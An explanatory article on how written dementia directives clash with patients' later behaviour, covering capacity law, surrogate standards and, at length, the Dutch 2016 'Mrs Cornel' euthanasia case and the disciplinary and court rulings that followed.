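# When a written dementia directive clashes with what the patient now does

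## What is a dementia directive, and how can it clash with later behavior?

An advance directive is a written statement in which a person, while competent, says how she wants to be treated after she loses the ability to decide. In a dementia directive, she describes a stage of Alzheimer's disease or a similar condition and says what doctors and family should do, or stop doing, once she reaches it. About 57 million people had dementia in 2019, and Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, gives a projection of more than 150 million by 2050.

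The conflict arises when the patient reaches that stage and doesn't behave as her directive would suggest. She pushes away the doctor whose help she asked for, eats the food she supposedly refused, or just seems happy. Her family and doctors then have instructions she wrote when she was able to decide for herself, but she no longer can and now seems to want something else.

### Instructions and surrogates

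A person writing a directive can give instructions or name a surrogate, who decides for a patient without capacity. Many people do both in one document. The model form in the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 2026, has a part for each. In the instructions part, the signer can mark a box to refuse life-sustaining treatment if she has a lasting condition that prevents her from communicating with people she cares about, caring for herself, and recognizing family and friends.

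A dementia directive may include a trigger condition, the situation in which others should carry it out. Somebody has to judge whether that situation has arrived, and the American Medical Association's *Advance Directives* (2022) tells doctors to check this before they start or continue treatment. The check can be difficult. If the trigger is no longer recognizing family, for example, it could be argued either way whether a woman meets it when she lights up as her daughter walks in but calls her by her sister's name.

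A written instruction records what the patient wanted but cannot adapt to circumstances she did not foresee. A surrogate can reconsider in light of the patient's current state, but may guess wrong about what she would want. Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, recommends combining the two for people with early Alzheimer's disease. She acknowledges that surrogates' guesses often differ from patients' actual preferences, and thinks written guidance would narrow the gap, though she adds that evidence for this is lacking. The combination helps less when a patient protests against what her directive clearly says, because the surrogate still has to choose which to follow.

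### Capacity for one decision and not another

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Doctors and courts used to treat a person as either having capacity for all decisions or having lost it entirely. Assessors now look at one decision, at one time, in one setting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. A woman with moderate dementia may be able to choose between two care homes but unable to understand a choice between surgery and chemotherapy. She may manage better between doses of a drug that makes her drowsy, or with someone she knows in the room.

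Most theorists agree that decision-making capacity has four components: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning about them. Appreciation is the easiest to miss. The encyclopedia's example is an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they told her, including that they think she may die, but then she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. People have these abilities to different degrees, but capacity for a particular decision must be judged yes or no, because someone has to make the final decision.

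Utah law requires much less capacity to appoint a surrogate than to write an instruction. A person writing an instruction must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits, while a person appointing a surrogate need only recognize the surrogate and understand in general how the two of them are related. So a woman could lose the ability to write an instruction about feeding tubes and still validly name her daughter to decide about them.

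Some theorists go further and hold that a patient may have the capacity to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it, because a mistaken refusal would harm her much more than a mistaken acceptance. Critics reply that higher stakes do not reduce a person's abilities. That seems right, but the proposal is about how much risk of error others should tolerate before they step in.

A directive has no force while its author has capacity. The AMA says it never takes precedence over what a patient with capacity wants now. If she changes her mind while she still has capacity, she has revised her decision and there is no clash. A finding of incapacity can therefore determine whether the directive applies. In *Re PW*, an English judge, Poole (2021), had to make that finding overnight, in a telephone hearing that ended at 3:25 in the morning.

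Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease, had a stomach tumor and severe anemia, and her doctors thought she urgently needed a transfusion. In 2001 she had signed a document refusing blood under any circumstances. When a geriatrician asked whether she would take blood if it would save her life, she said yes, if it was clean. Half an hour later she told him that she would not take it, that she would die in that case, and that she had made her peace with Jehovah. He wrote in his notes that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse. By the hearing he had changed his mind. She could not remember why she was in the hospital, and her second set of answers now seemed to him to be recited formulas. The judge, Poole, accepted this and found that she lacked capacity. If he had accepted the geriatrician's first opinion instead, her refusal would have bound the hospital, and she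 might well have died as a result.

### The usual order of decision

For patients without capacity, medical ethics has a standard sequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls the orthodox view:

1. If the patient left a directive with instructions, honor it.
2. If she did not, use substituted judgment: decide as she would have decided if she still had capacity, working from her past choices and values.
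3. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, or she never had capacity, use the best interests standard: decide by what is good for the patient.

The AMA gives doctors much the same advice, except that it treats the directive as the first piece of evidence for substituted judgment. Under the best-interests standard, it tells the surrogate to weigh pain and suffering, the likely benefit, any impairment the treatment may cause, and quality of life as the patient experiences it.

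The ranking rests on respect for autonomy. Doctors must defer to a competent patient even when they think she is choosing badly. On the orthodox view, they should still defer to her after she loses capacity, by following the choice she made while competent. Philosophers use the term "precedent autonomy" for the authority this earlier choice has over her later treatment.

Under English law, a valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment binds the doctors, whether or not they think it serves the patient's best interests. Without one, the decision-maker goes straight to best interests and must consider the patient's past and present wishes, including anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. A directive that fails as a binding refusal can therefore still count as evidence, alongside what she seems to want now.

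Lawyers first developed directives and substituted judgment for patients who had lost consciousness. In the United States, public debate grew with the Quinlan case of 1976, in which the father of an unconscious young woman wanted doctors to remove her respirator. Putting the directive first is easy to defend for such a patient, because she does not feel the tube or miss it when it is gone, and she has no present wishes that could compete with what she wrote. Poole quotes an earlier judge, Munby, who reasoned that a directive is always revocable in principle but becomes irrevocable in effect when its author has lost both capacity and any ability to express wishes, because nobody is left who could revoke it.

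### Why dementia is different

A patient with dementia may have lost capacity for the decision in question, but she is awake, has likes and dislikes, and can act on them. The encyclopedia's entry on directives describes a hypothetical woman who identified so strongly with her intellect that she did not want her life prolonged with Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer has that concern. She enjoys gardening and music, and perhaps the company of people she is close to. Her interests are narrower than they were, and they favor staying alive. *That was just your life* (Vulliermet and Kenis, 2024) describes a more everyday case, in which a patient wrote a do-not-resuscitate order before her diagnosis and now expresses a wish for treatment.

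Substituted judgment, the next standard on the list, does not avoid the conflict because it can be read in two ways. A surrogate can ask what the patient would have wanted before she lost capacity, which usually leads back to the directive. Or, as Sergeant recommends, the surrogate can ask what she would want now if she had the cognitive ability to express it. The difference hardly matters for an unconscious patient, but the two questions can have opposite answers for someone with dementia who still cares about things.

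People also disagree about how well anyone can plan for dementia in a directive. Porteri thinks directives are especially advisable in Alzheimer's disease because its course is fairly well known. A doctor can describe it soon after diagnosis, so the patient has a more specific idea of what she is planning for. Vulliermet and Kenis stress how much onset and progression vary from person to person, and deny that anyone can predict the exact extent of decline. These views are compatible because a doctor can describe the typical stages without knowing what a particular patient will be like in them. Porteri also grants that nobody knows how severe dementia feels from the inside. Clashes between directives and later behavior arise mostly because patients can't know these things when they write.

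The law has been slow to deal with contrary behavior, meaning words or acts of a patient without capacity that seem to oppose what she asked for in her directive. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), the model for Utah's statute, notes that state laws are typically silent on what happens when patients object to a surrogate's deciding for them. Utah now partly addresses this by letting a patient object to the finding that she lacks capacity, whether aloud, in writing or by any other act that clearly indicates her objection. Others must then treat her as having capacity unless, for example, a second examiner confirms the finding. If she is asking for life-sustaining treatment that others want to withhold, the second examiner's opinion is not enough, and except in emergencies the matter goes to court unless she withdraws her objection.

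Under English law, a patient's later behavior can invalidate the directive itself. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires a person to have capacity to withdraw an advance refusal, but the refusal is also invalid if she has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. The judge in Mrs W's case, Poole, read this to cover words as well as acts, including those after a patient loses capacity. On that basis, he held her refusal of blood invalid and found a transfusion to be in her best interests.

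Her remark about clean blood was only part of his reasoning. The year before, while presumably competent, she had given her children power over her medical care, except for life-sustaining treatment. She knew they were hostile to her religion, and she told them nothing about refusing blood. She had also insisted that a hospital remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records. The judgment leaves open whether one sentence from a confused patient would have been enough by itself.

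### Three kinds of clash

A patient with dementia may resist what she requested in her directive. In 2016, a Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease seemed to do this when a doctor ended her life under her written directive. A patient may also accept what others say she refused, as Nora Harris of Oregon did when she kept taking food from a spoon. Or she may be content in a state she had called intolerable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described such a case using Margo, a real and cheerful patient, but he imagined her directive against prolonging her life.

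These call for different questions. With resistance, one has to ask what the patient is resisting: it may be death, or it may be a needle and a stranger's hand on her arm. With acceptance, one has to ask whether opening her mouth expresses a wish to live, a liking for the food, or very little. Contentment is contrary behavior only in a loose sense, since Margo does nothing against the directive and would not remember having written one. What her good cheer puts in doubt is the forecast behind it, that life with dementia would be miserable. (Dworkin would deny that misery was ever the point.)

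Patients can also resist a directive to keep them alive. The encyclopedia includes a sample directive from a self-described fighter who wants life-sustaining treatment no matter what. If she later keeps pulling out her feeding tube, she is resisting her own instruction as much as the Dutch patient seemed to.

### Three kinds of act

What others would have to do to the patient also matters. They might end her life with drugs, or withhold medical treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, and let her die of the illness. Or they might withhold hand-feeding, which means giving food and drink by spoon or cup rather than artificially by tube or drip.

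Directives have the least legal support when they request euthanasia. In the Netherlands and Belgium, people can make this request in a directive. In England and Wales, an advance decision can only refuse specified treatment. Sergeant notes that in many countries surrogates may stop life-extending measures for a patient without capacity, but the law generally forbids them to choose euthanasia for her.

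People ordinarily use directives to refuse treatment, yet the philosophical dispute centers on these refusals. According to *Eudaimonia and well-being*, a paper on the moral authority of directives in dementia, the most contested directives are those in which people refuse treatment expressly to shorten their lives after dementia begins.

Standard forms are poorly suited to refusing hand-feeding. The section on food and liquids in Utah's form applies to a person who cannot swallow and needs a tube or other means to stay alive. The English form for appointing a surrogate lists food and water as life-sustaining treatment only when they are not given by mouth. Someone who wants to refuse hand-feeding has to add that in her own words, and even then a nurse or judge may not accept that a patient can refuse it in advance.

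Whether it is right to follow a directive may depend on the act involved, even for the same patient and the same directive. Withholding antibiotics, giving a lethal drug and no longer offering food can all end in death, but a woman with dementia would experience them differently. She may never notice that nobody has prescribed an antibiotic. She will probably notice a doctor holding her still to give the drug, and she may notice that lunch has not come. The acts also differ for the people who carry them out. A doctor who gives a lethal drug causes the death directly, while an aide who stops offering food has to keep it from someone who may be reaching for it.

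The three cases are hard to compare because each pairs one kind of behavior with a different act. Someone who believes the Dutch doctor should have stopped may be reacting to the patient's resistance or to the fact that the doctor was killing her. To find out which, we can imagine the same woman resisting a different act, such as pushing away an antibiotic that she had asked in writing always to receive.

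## What happened in the Dutch case of 2016?

On April 22, 2016, in a nursing home in The Hague, Marinou Arends, a doctor specializing in elderly care, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The woman had requested euthanasia in writing while she had capacity, but by the time she died she no longer knew what the word meant. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022), which defends Arends's decision, calls her by the pseudonym Mrs Cornel.

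### The Euthanasia Act

Ending someone's life at her request is still a crime in the Netherlands, with a maximum sentence of twelve years. Since 2002, the Euthanasia Act has exempted doctors who meet six due care criteria and report the death. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, sets them out. The doctor must:

1. be satisfied that the patient has made a voluntary and well-considered request;
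2. be satisfied that she is suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement;
3. have told her about her situation and prognosis;
4. have concluded, together with her, that she has no reasonable alternative;
5. have consulted at least one independent doctor, who must see her and give a written opinion on the first four points;
6. end her life with due medical care.

Several of these depend on the patient being able to discuss her situation. Under a separate clause, if a patient aged 16 or over can no longer express her will, a doctor may act on a request she wrote earlier, provided she could reasonably judge her own interests when she wrote it. The due care criteria then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), but the Act does not list them. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) confirmed in its ruling on this case that doctors may use the clause for patients with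 advanced dementia.

The clause permits euthanasia, but no patient has a right to it and no doctor has to provide it, whatever the directive says. Doctors rarely rely on a directive alone. Of the 947 dementia cases they reported from 2012 through 2019, Buijsen counts 14 in which the doctor acted on a written directive. A regional committee reviews the doctor's report only after the euthanasia, so a doctor with a doubtful case cannot get a ruling in advance.

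### Two versions of the directive

Three of Mrs Cornel's brothers developed dementia, as did her mother, who spent twelve years in an institution with it. Mrs Cornel became forgetful in 2007, and a geriatrician diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in the autumn of 2012. That October she signed a euthanasia request on a printed form from the Dutch right-to-die society and attached a dementia clause she had written by hand. In January 2015 she signed a typed revision of the clause. Her family doctor went through each version with her and thought she had capacity both times. Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg's *Beslissing in de zaak onder nummer C2018.352* (2019), the appeal decision in a disciplinary case against Arends, contains both texts.

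In her 2012 directive, she asked for euthanasia to take place when she was "still to some degree decisionally competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she asked for it "when I myself think the time is ripe". (The English translation is by the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which assess doctors' reports of euthanasia.) She also changed the last sentence. In 2012 she trusted that she might have voluntary euthanasia once her life had reached the situation she described. In 2015 she trusted that it would happen "at my request" once her quality of life had become poor enough.

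The rest stayed almost the same. She definitely did not want to live in an institution for elderly people with dementia. She wrote that she knew what she was talking about, because her mother's years in one had traumatized her. She wanted a dignified farewell from the people she loved, and in 2015 she added that the farewell should come in time.

Neither version quite fits the situation in which Arends used it. The first refers to a time when Mrs Cornel would still have some capacity, and the second seems to leave the timing to her. But a directive is supposed to replace a request the patient can no longer make, so it is odd to write one that depends on her making that request.

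Drawing on a book Arends later wrote, Wijsbek and Nys explain that the Royal Dutch Medical Association in those years still wanted patients to confirm their wish just before the doctor gave the drugs, and that the geriatrician had told Mrs Cornel so. *In vertrouwen*, Pijnakker's Leiden doctoral thesis (2022), recounts that prosecutors found more definite evidence in Mrs Cornel's medical file. In a letter of January 2013, the geriatrician reported telling her and her husband that she could have euthanasia only while she still had capacity. This advice was legally wrong. Her husband's statement to an investigating judge matched the letter.

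Buijsen still calls the reason for the change a mystery. The letter makes the change less mysterious, but it predates the revision by two years and doesn't explain why she rewrote the clause when she did. Her intention also remains uncertain. Even if she thought she had to ask in time, she may still have wanted euthanasia if she missed the moment, or she may never have considered what should happen then.

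By signing the form, she accepted a printed statement that a doctor might carry out her request even though she might have changed her mind had she been fully conscious. Read literally, this concerns what she would have decided with a clear mind. It less clearly covers a confused patient who says no. The wording was also the society's rather than her own. On another form, she authorized her husband and daughter to bring the directive to her doctor's attention and see that the doctor took it seriously.

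### Seven weeks in the nursing home

Mrs Cornel never asked her family doctor to carry out the request. In the early years she said at checkups that she was doing fine. During 2015 she lost the capacity to make the decision. She slept badly, phoned people at night and did not always recognize her husband, and by December she was going to day care five times a week. At home she often said she wanted to die, and a few minutes later she would say, "But not now."

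In late January 2016 the family doctor asked the patient whether she knew what euthanasia was. She didn't, and when the doctor explained it, she thought it went too far. The doctor told her she might have to go into a nursing home if she got worse. "All right, maybe then," she said. This was about as close as she came to confirming the directive to a doctor, and by then she could not understand what she was agreeing to.

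Her husband could no longer care for her, and on March 3 she moved to a closed ward in the home where Arends worked. That day he told Arends about the directive and asked her to act on it.

Mrs Cornel had been a nursery-school teacher, and on the ward she seems to have thought she still was. She gave the other residents tasks, became upset when they ignored her, and hit, bit and scratched the staff who stepped in. She did not recognize herself in the mirror. She and her husband had not spent a night apart in more than fifty years of marriage, and now she walked the corridors at night, banging on doors to find him. She recognized him when he visited, but she also mistook other men, and occasionally a woman, for him. Carers reported that she said about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Once she suggested that they hang her from a doorway, then said it was too low.

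There was also evidence that the patient did not want to die, much of it in Arends's own notes. On March 8, Arends asked her whether she wanted to go on living with dementia. She said several times that she did, and that she did not want to die. Two days later she said she would rather be dead if she became ill, but not now. On March 29 a visiting consultant asked her outright whether she wanted to die, and she laughed it off, saying not yet, it wasn't that bad. Most mornings she was calm. Buijsen mentions a doctor, later a witness in the case, who found her cheerful and happy when he saw her.

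What she said depended partly on the circumstances. According to a carer, she said she wanted to die whenever she was under stress, while she mostly answered "not now" when someone asked her directly. So the figure of twenty times a day may reflect her frequent distress more than any settled wish to die.

Arends took the shifting answers as signs of confusion. In her book, as Pijnakker summarizes it, she argues that only a person with capacity can be in doubt. Mrs Cornel could choose between juice and milk, but not between euthanasia and years in an institution. The philosopher and criminal lawyer Klaas Rozemond replied that "not that bad yet" could mean she might want euthanasia later, and that Arends should have waited. Pijnakker finds this hard to accept because it credits Mrs Cornel with a coherent view of her future that she no longer had. That objection is fair if the remark is read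 as a considered plan, but it doesn't explain what harm waiting would have done. The explanation lies in how Arends saw Mrs Cornel's suffering.

### How Arends decided

Arends received the two written requests on March 24, four weeks before the death. She had been watching Mrs Cornel for long stretches and, with the husband's permission, filmed her. Among other things, she looked for signs that her patient was getting used to the home. She told the disciplinary judges that she and her team gave 99 percent of residents an acceptable life on the ward, but had failed with Mrs Cornel. On April 5 the team concluded that suffering now predominated.

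She consulted widely, as the bodies that later criticized her acknowledged. She talked to the home's chief physician, the family doctor, and the End-of-Life Clinic, which takes on euthanasia requests that other doctors decline. A psychiatrist saw Mrs Cornel on April 9 and a retired internist on April 15. Both were independent euthanasia consultants, and both concluded that the case met all the due care criteria. Arends said later that none of the professionals she consulted had objected.

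Arends also relied on a guide that the medical association and two government departments had published in December 2015. It dropped the demand for a last-minute confirmation. A doctor could now honor a written request from a patient with late-stage dementia who was suffering unbearably, even if the patient could no longer make the request clear in words or gestures. Arends said she would not have gone ahead without the guide.

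Arends, the doctor, gave up her anonymity in a Dutch television interview in June 2020, which DutchNews.nl's *Doctor cleared of murder in euthanasia case* (2020) reports. She had asked Mrs Cornel three times what she would think of being helped to die, and never got a yes. Once Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that was going a bit far, and Arends saw in her eyes that she no longer understood. Arends said that taking the step without confirmation was "tremendously difficult, but for the best", and that she would do it again. She believed that the alternative was about seven years of suffering, the average stay in the home, and that euthanasia was what her patient had longed for, by which she meant the wish in the directive.

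### April 22, 2016

Nobody told Mrs Cornel what was going to happen. The health inspectorate later pointed out that she had been making plans that day to go out to dinner with her family in the evening.

Mrs Cornel's husband, daughter, son-in-law and sister were with her. Arends put 15 milligrams of the sedative midazolam (Dormicum) into Mrs Cornel's coffee, as she had agreed with the husband and daughter. When the review committee asked why she had hidden it, Arends said Mrs Cornel would probably have refused to take it. On television she said she had wanted to spare her panic. Both reasons may well be true, but Arends conceded more with the first, because it means she expected a refusal and made sure Mrs Cornel had no chance to give one.

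After 45 minutes Mrs Cornel was still awake, and Arends injected another 10 milligrams under her skin. She did not like the needle. Once she had stopped noticing things like people moving the furniture, an ambulance nurse put in a drip, which took about fifteen minutes because her veins were difficult. She hardly reacted, though at one point she pulled back.

Arends then began to inject 2,000 milligrams of thiopental, which induces a coma. While the drug was going in, Mrs Cornel sat up. Her family put her back down and Arends injected the rest. When Mrs Cornel had stopped breathing and no longer responded, Arends gave her rocuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. Seven minutes later, Arends confirmed that she was dead.

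### Resistance, shock reaction or reflex

People have described those few seconds in very different words.

| Who, and when | The movement | The family's part |
|---|---|---|
| Arends, written report to the review committee, 2016 | She woke and put up physical resistance | |
| Arends questioned by the committee, 2016, in the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' account | She sat up, which is what Arends had meant by resistance | They held her |
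| Regional disciplinary board, 2018 | Possibly a shock reaction, or a physical response to the needle or drugs | They laid her back |
| Expert at the criminal trial, 2019 | A reflex that did not reach consciousness | |
| Arends on television, 2020 | Could just as well be called a shock reaction | |
| DutchNews.nl, 2020 | She appeared to sit up and draw back | Her son-in-law pushed her down |
| Buijsen, 2022 | She woke and tried to sit up | They helped to hold her down |
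| Wijsbek and Nys, 2022 | She half rose, as if waking | Her son-in-law gently laid her back |

These accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ over how much force the family used and whether the movement meant anything. The later writers tend to describe the force in words that match their opinions of the case. Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court's rulings are badly flawed, while Wijsbek and Nys support the outcome. The words "gently" and "down" are therefore probably weak evidence of how much force was used.

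The word "resistance" is harder to set aside, because Arends chose it herself before anyone had accused her of anything. In her book she blames it for everything that followed. She says that nursing-home staff used the word for any patient who found something unpleasant, and that Mrs Cornel had not really resisted or hit out with her hands. This is a plausible account of how nursing-home staff talk, but she gave it only after the word had caused her trouble. A patient who finds an injection unpleasant and sits up is also still reacting against something.

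Arends thought the choice of word made no difference to what she should do. She told the committee that what Mrs Cornel expressed at that moment was not relevant, because Mrs Cornel lacked capacity, and that stopping would not have been appropriate. According to the inspectorate, Arends also said she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had told her beforehand that she did not want to die. The review committee and two disciplinary boards found that Arends had acted without sufficient care, but the criminal court cleared her and the Supreme Court upheld its judgment.

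## What did the Dutch courts decide, and why did they disagree?

Five bodies ruled on Mrs Cornel's death over about four years. The review committee ruled first, as it does whenever a doctor reports euthanasia. It found a lack of due care, which it must report to the health inspectorate and the public prosecutors. The inspectorate brought disciplinary proceedings against Arends, and the prosecutors put her on trial, the first trial of a doctor over euthanasia since the Act took effect in 2002. The Supreme Court ruled on both cases on April 21, 2020.

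| Body and outcome | Was the directive clear enough? | Did Arends have to ask her patient? | Was the hidden sedative acceptable? | Did the movement require a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review committee, 2016: lack of due care | No | Spoken confirmation not required, but she had to heed signs of refusal | No | Yes |
| Regional disciplinary board, July 2018: reprimand | No | She had to try | Not without trying to discuss it | Left open |
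| Central disciplinary board, March 2019: warning | No, though her reading was understandable | She had to try | Sedation yes, but she had to try to discuss it | No |
| District court, September 2019: not punishable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Supreme Court, April 2020: upheld the district court, quashed the central board's decision | Yes, read in context | Not once meaningful communication was impossible | Yes | No general rule; it let the district court's finding stand |

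### The review committee

The committee accepted much of what Arends had done. Buijsen recounts that it agreed Mrs Cornel's suffering could be unbearable without being constant, and that her family doctor and geriatrician had explained her prognosis while she could still understand it. It also saw no reasonable alternative, because she missed her husband, who could neither look after her at home nor move in with her.

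The committee objected to the directive, however. The 2012 and 2015 clauses seemed to contradict each other, and it doubted that Mrs Cornel had meant the document to replace a spoken request. Because death is irreversible, it thought Arends should have taken the more cautious reading, that Mrs Cornel wanted euthanasia only if she asked for it when the time came. She never asked, so on this reading there was no request, written or spoken.

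The review committee (RTE in its Dutch abbreviation) also objected to what happened on April 22. Its *Oordeel 2016-85* (2016) found that Arends had crossed a line by giving the sedative and by carrying on when her patient reacted against the drip and the drugs. The committee thought she had hidden the sedative so that Mrs Cornel could not resist. It reasoned that a patient who cannot decide about euthanasia may still have a will of her own about a needle, even if she no longer understands what the needle is for. So Arends should have stopped to consider what her patient's movement meant, and should not have continued once the family had to hold her patient. The committee said doctors must avoid coercion, and even the appearance of it, at all costs.

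Pijnakker finds it paradoxical that the committee in effect required Mrs Cornel to accept the procedure without protest when nobody had asked her to consent to it. Pijnakker compares her to a child who instinctively fights off a needle. The comparison is limited because adults who hold a child still for a vaccination are confident it is good for her, whereas people were still arguing about whether death was good for Mrs Cornel.

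### The disciplinary boards

The inspectorate received the committee's judgment in December 2016 and took Arends to the regional disciplinary board in The Hague. She had retired a month after the death. On appeal, the central disciplinary board (Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg) recorded that she was a trained euthanasia consultant with five years' experience of advising other doctors.

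The regional board set a stricter standard for directives than any of the other bodies. Because ending a life is irreversible and morally contested, the board held that, in principle, a doctor may act only on a text that can be read in just one way. Mrs Cornel had let the time pass when she still had some capacity. Her later clause made her own request the decisive event, rather than her admission to a nursing home.

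The board also rejected Arends's view that nothing her patient said could matter any longer. It held that a patient with dementia keeps the right to refuse euthanasia, even after asking for it in writing. It pointed out that even before compulsory treatment, staff must first ask for the patient's permission in terms she can understand. Arends had not tried to tell her patient what she was planning, and the board accepted that such a conversation might have led to a postponement. It thought nobody could now establish what the patient's movement had meant.

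On appeal, the central board was more sympathetic. It observed that patients write directives without a lawyer, so some interpretation is unavoidable, and a doctor should consider the patient's behavior and consult her family and other professionals. It thought Arends had probably understood Mrs Cornel correctly, and it did not fault the care Arends had taken in weighing the matter. Even so, it held that the two clauses were too unclear about when euthanasia should take place, and that the Act's requirement of a voluntary and well-considered request was not met.

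This combination is strange, because it is hard to see what more a doctor could do with a patient's clumsy sentence than carefully reach a reading that is probably right. The best defense of the board is that a doctor should be more certain than that before giving a lethal injection.

The central board allowed doctors to give a sedative in a way that does not upset the patient. But the doctor must at least try to discuss the plan, the timing and the method, including the sedative, even with a patient who has no capacity at all. If the patient will not cooperate, the doctor may have to postpone the euthanasia or give it up. The board found that Arends did not have to stop when the patient moved, because the movement could have been a fright or a physical response to the needle or the drugs. It reduced the reprimand to a warning, the lighter sanction.

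### The criminal trial

The prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, in the alternative, with murder. In court they argued for a murder conviction without punishment. They accepted a surprising amount of Arends's account, given how serious that charge is.

The prosecutors thought the directive was clear. They had found the letter in which the geriatrician gave wrong legal advice, which neither the committee nor the boards had taken into account. They took the directive to mean that Mrs Cornel wanted to choose the moment herself while she was still at home, and that admission to a nursing home was "a literal deadline" after which she wanted euthanasia in any case. They did not object to the sedative either. They thought that discussing the time and method would only have frightened her, and noted that the review committees had approved other cases in which doctors skipped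 that discussion.

The remaining question was whether Arends should have asked her patient if she still wanted to die. The prosecutor argued that everyone has the same right to life, whatever their mental state, so if a patient without capacity makes known, in words or otherwise, that she wants to live, the doctor must not carry out her earlier request. In the prosecutor's view, this holds even if she does not understand the consequences and prolongs her own suffering. Because such a patient can't be expected to withdraw her directive unprompted, the doctor has to ask. If her answers vary, the wish to live counts for more. Under this rule Arends could not have gone ahead, because her patient had said she wanted to go on living.

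The prosecutor based this on the parliamentary debates about the Act, which support both sides. Ministers had explained that a written request has its own legal force because a doctor cannot check it with a patient who has lost capacity. They had also said that a doctor must not proceed if a patient with dementia can still make her will known and does not want euthanasia. In their view, the directive would mainly guide doctors once the patient could no longer express her will *coherently*. Pijnakker notices that the prosecutor gradually replaces "coherent" with "concrete". The difference matters because "I don't want to die" is a concrete statement, whoever makes it, but it may not be part of a coherent view of one's situation.

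The district court looked up "coherent" in the standard Dutch dictionary, which defines it as "clear and connected". The judges took this to mean that the words must be meaningful. They had watched Arends's recordings and could make no sense of what Mrs Cornel said. They held that a person who can still form words but no longer understands what they mean is not expressing her will coherently. They therefore also held that Arends had no duty to ask and did not have to treat the conflicting remarks as a reason to stop. They knew that doctors should try to ask under the profession's guidelines, but thought the guidelines were stricter than the law.

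A dictionary is weak support for this conclusion, though the principle at least applies equally to Mrs Cornel's remarks about wanting to live and her remarks about wanting to die. If neither expressed her will, the case for euthanasia rested on the directive and her visible distress.

The court found the directive unambiguous enough. If it had applied only while Mrs Cornel could choose the moment herself, it would merely have announced a later request. The court also accepted the expert's opinion that the movement was a reflex.

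The court discharged Arends from prosecution, though news reports usually call the outcome an acquittal, as Pans (2022) explained to a conference of euthanasia consultants in *Waar op te letten bij een wilsverklaring?*. The court found it proven that Arends had ended a life on request, but held that this was not punishable because she had met the due care criteria.

### Why they disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from the evidence. The geriatrician's letter might have persuaded the committee that the 2015 wording was not a deliberate change of plan, but it would probably not have persuaded the regional board, which wanted a text that was clear without explanation.

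The bodies also worried about different mistakes. The committee and the boards were most concerned that a doctor might kill someone who had not asked for it. The district court was more concerned that directives would become useless to the people who write them. Hardly any layperson could meet the regional board's standard. (One of the propositions Pans gave the consultants to debate was "I have never seen a good directive.")

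The central board and the district court could both have been right about the duty to ask, because a disciplinary board judges whether a doctor behaved as a good professional should, while a criminal court judges whether she committed a crime. The district court called the guidelines stricter than the law, which left room for a board to criticize conduct that was not criminal. This distinction does not reconcile their rulings on the directive, because there both were applying the Act's requirement of a voluntary and well-considered request.

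### An appeal with no effect on Arends

On September 26, 2019, the prosecutors announced that they would not appeal, according to a minister's answer to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Pijnakker reports that they wanted to spare Arends and the family, and the district court's judgment became final. The prosecutors instead asked the procurator general at the Supreme Court to put the legal questions to the Court, which he did in both the criminal and the disciplinary case.

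In its English summary, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands calls this an appeal "in the interest of the law", which allows the Court to clarify the law without changing anything for the people involved. Buijsen mistakenly describes the criminal case as a "leap-frog appeal", in which the parties skip the court of appeal and go straight to the highest court. A leap-frog appeal could still have changed the outcome for Arends, but that outcome was already settled by April 2020. Buijsen is right, however, that no court of appeal re-examined the facts.

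### The Supreme Court's test

The summary sets out the Court's main points briefly. The health and justice ministers explained them at greater length in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020). Together with Buijsen's and Pijnakker's accounts of the judgments, they yield the following test for a patient with advanced dementia:

1. **Capacity.** The patient can no longer form and express a will about ending her life. Until the doctor is convinced of this, the directive can at most support or clarify what the patient is asking for now.
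2. **Scope.** In the directive, she specifically asks for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will. If she has no unbearable physical suffering, she must also have made clear that she would find that state itself unbearable.
3. **Interpretation.** The doctor works out what the patient meant from all the circumstances as well as the wording. A fundamental contradiction can rule out euthanasia. One that concerns an irrelevant part of the text does not, and neither does one that still leaves only a single sensible reading.
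4. **Contrary behavior.** The doctor compares the patient's condition with the one she described, and watches for words or behavior that suggest they do not match.
5. **Suffering.** The patient is suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Her earlier prediction that she would suffer is not enough.
6. **Consultation.** The doctor has reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand. The Act itself requires one.
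7. **Execution.** The doctor takes into account that the patient may behave irrationally or unpredictably, which can justify giving her a sedative first.

Applying this to Mrs Cornel's directive, the Court held that she had clearly named her move to a nursing home as the moment for euthanasia. It considered the directive explicit even though she had never asked for euthanasia while she still could. It rejected the boards' principle that a directive leaves no room for interpretation. It also faulted the central board for starting from the review committee's judgment instead of reaching its own view of Arends's professional conduct.

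The fourth step matters most when a directive clashes with later behavior. If a patient objects while she can still form a will on the matter, she withdraws or changes her request. If she objects after she has lost that ability, the doctor can no longer automatically treat her words as a withdrawal, but they count as evidence of whether she is in the state she described and whether she is suffering.

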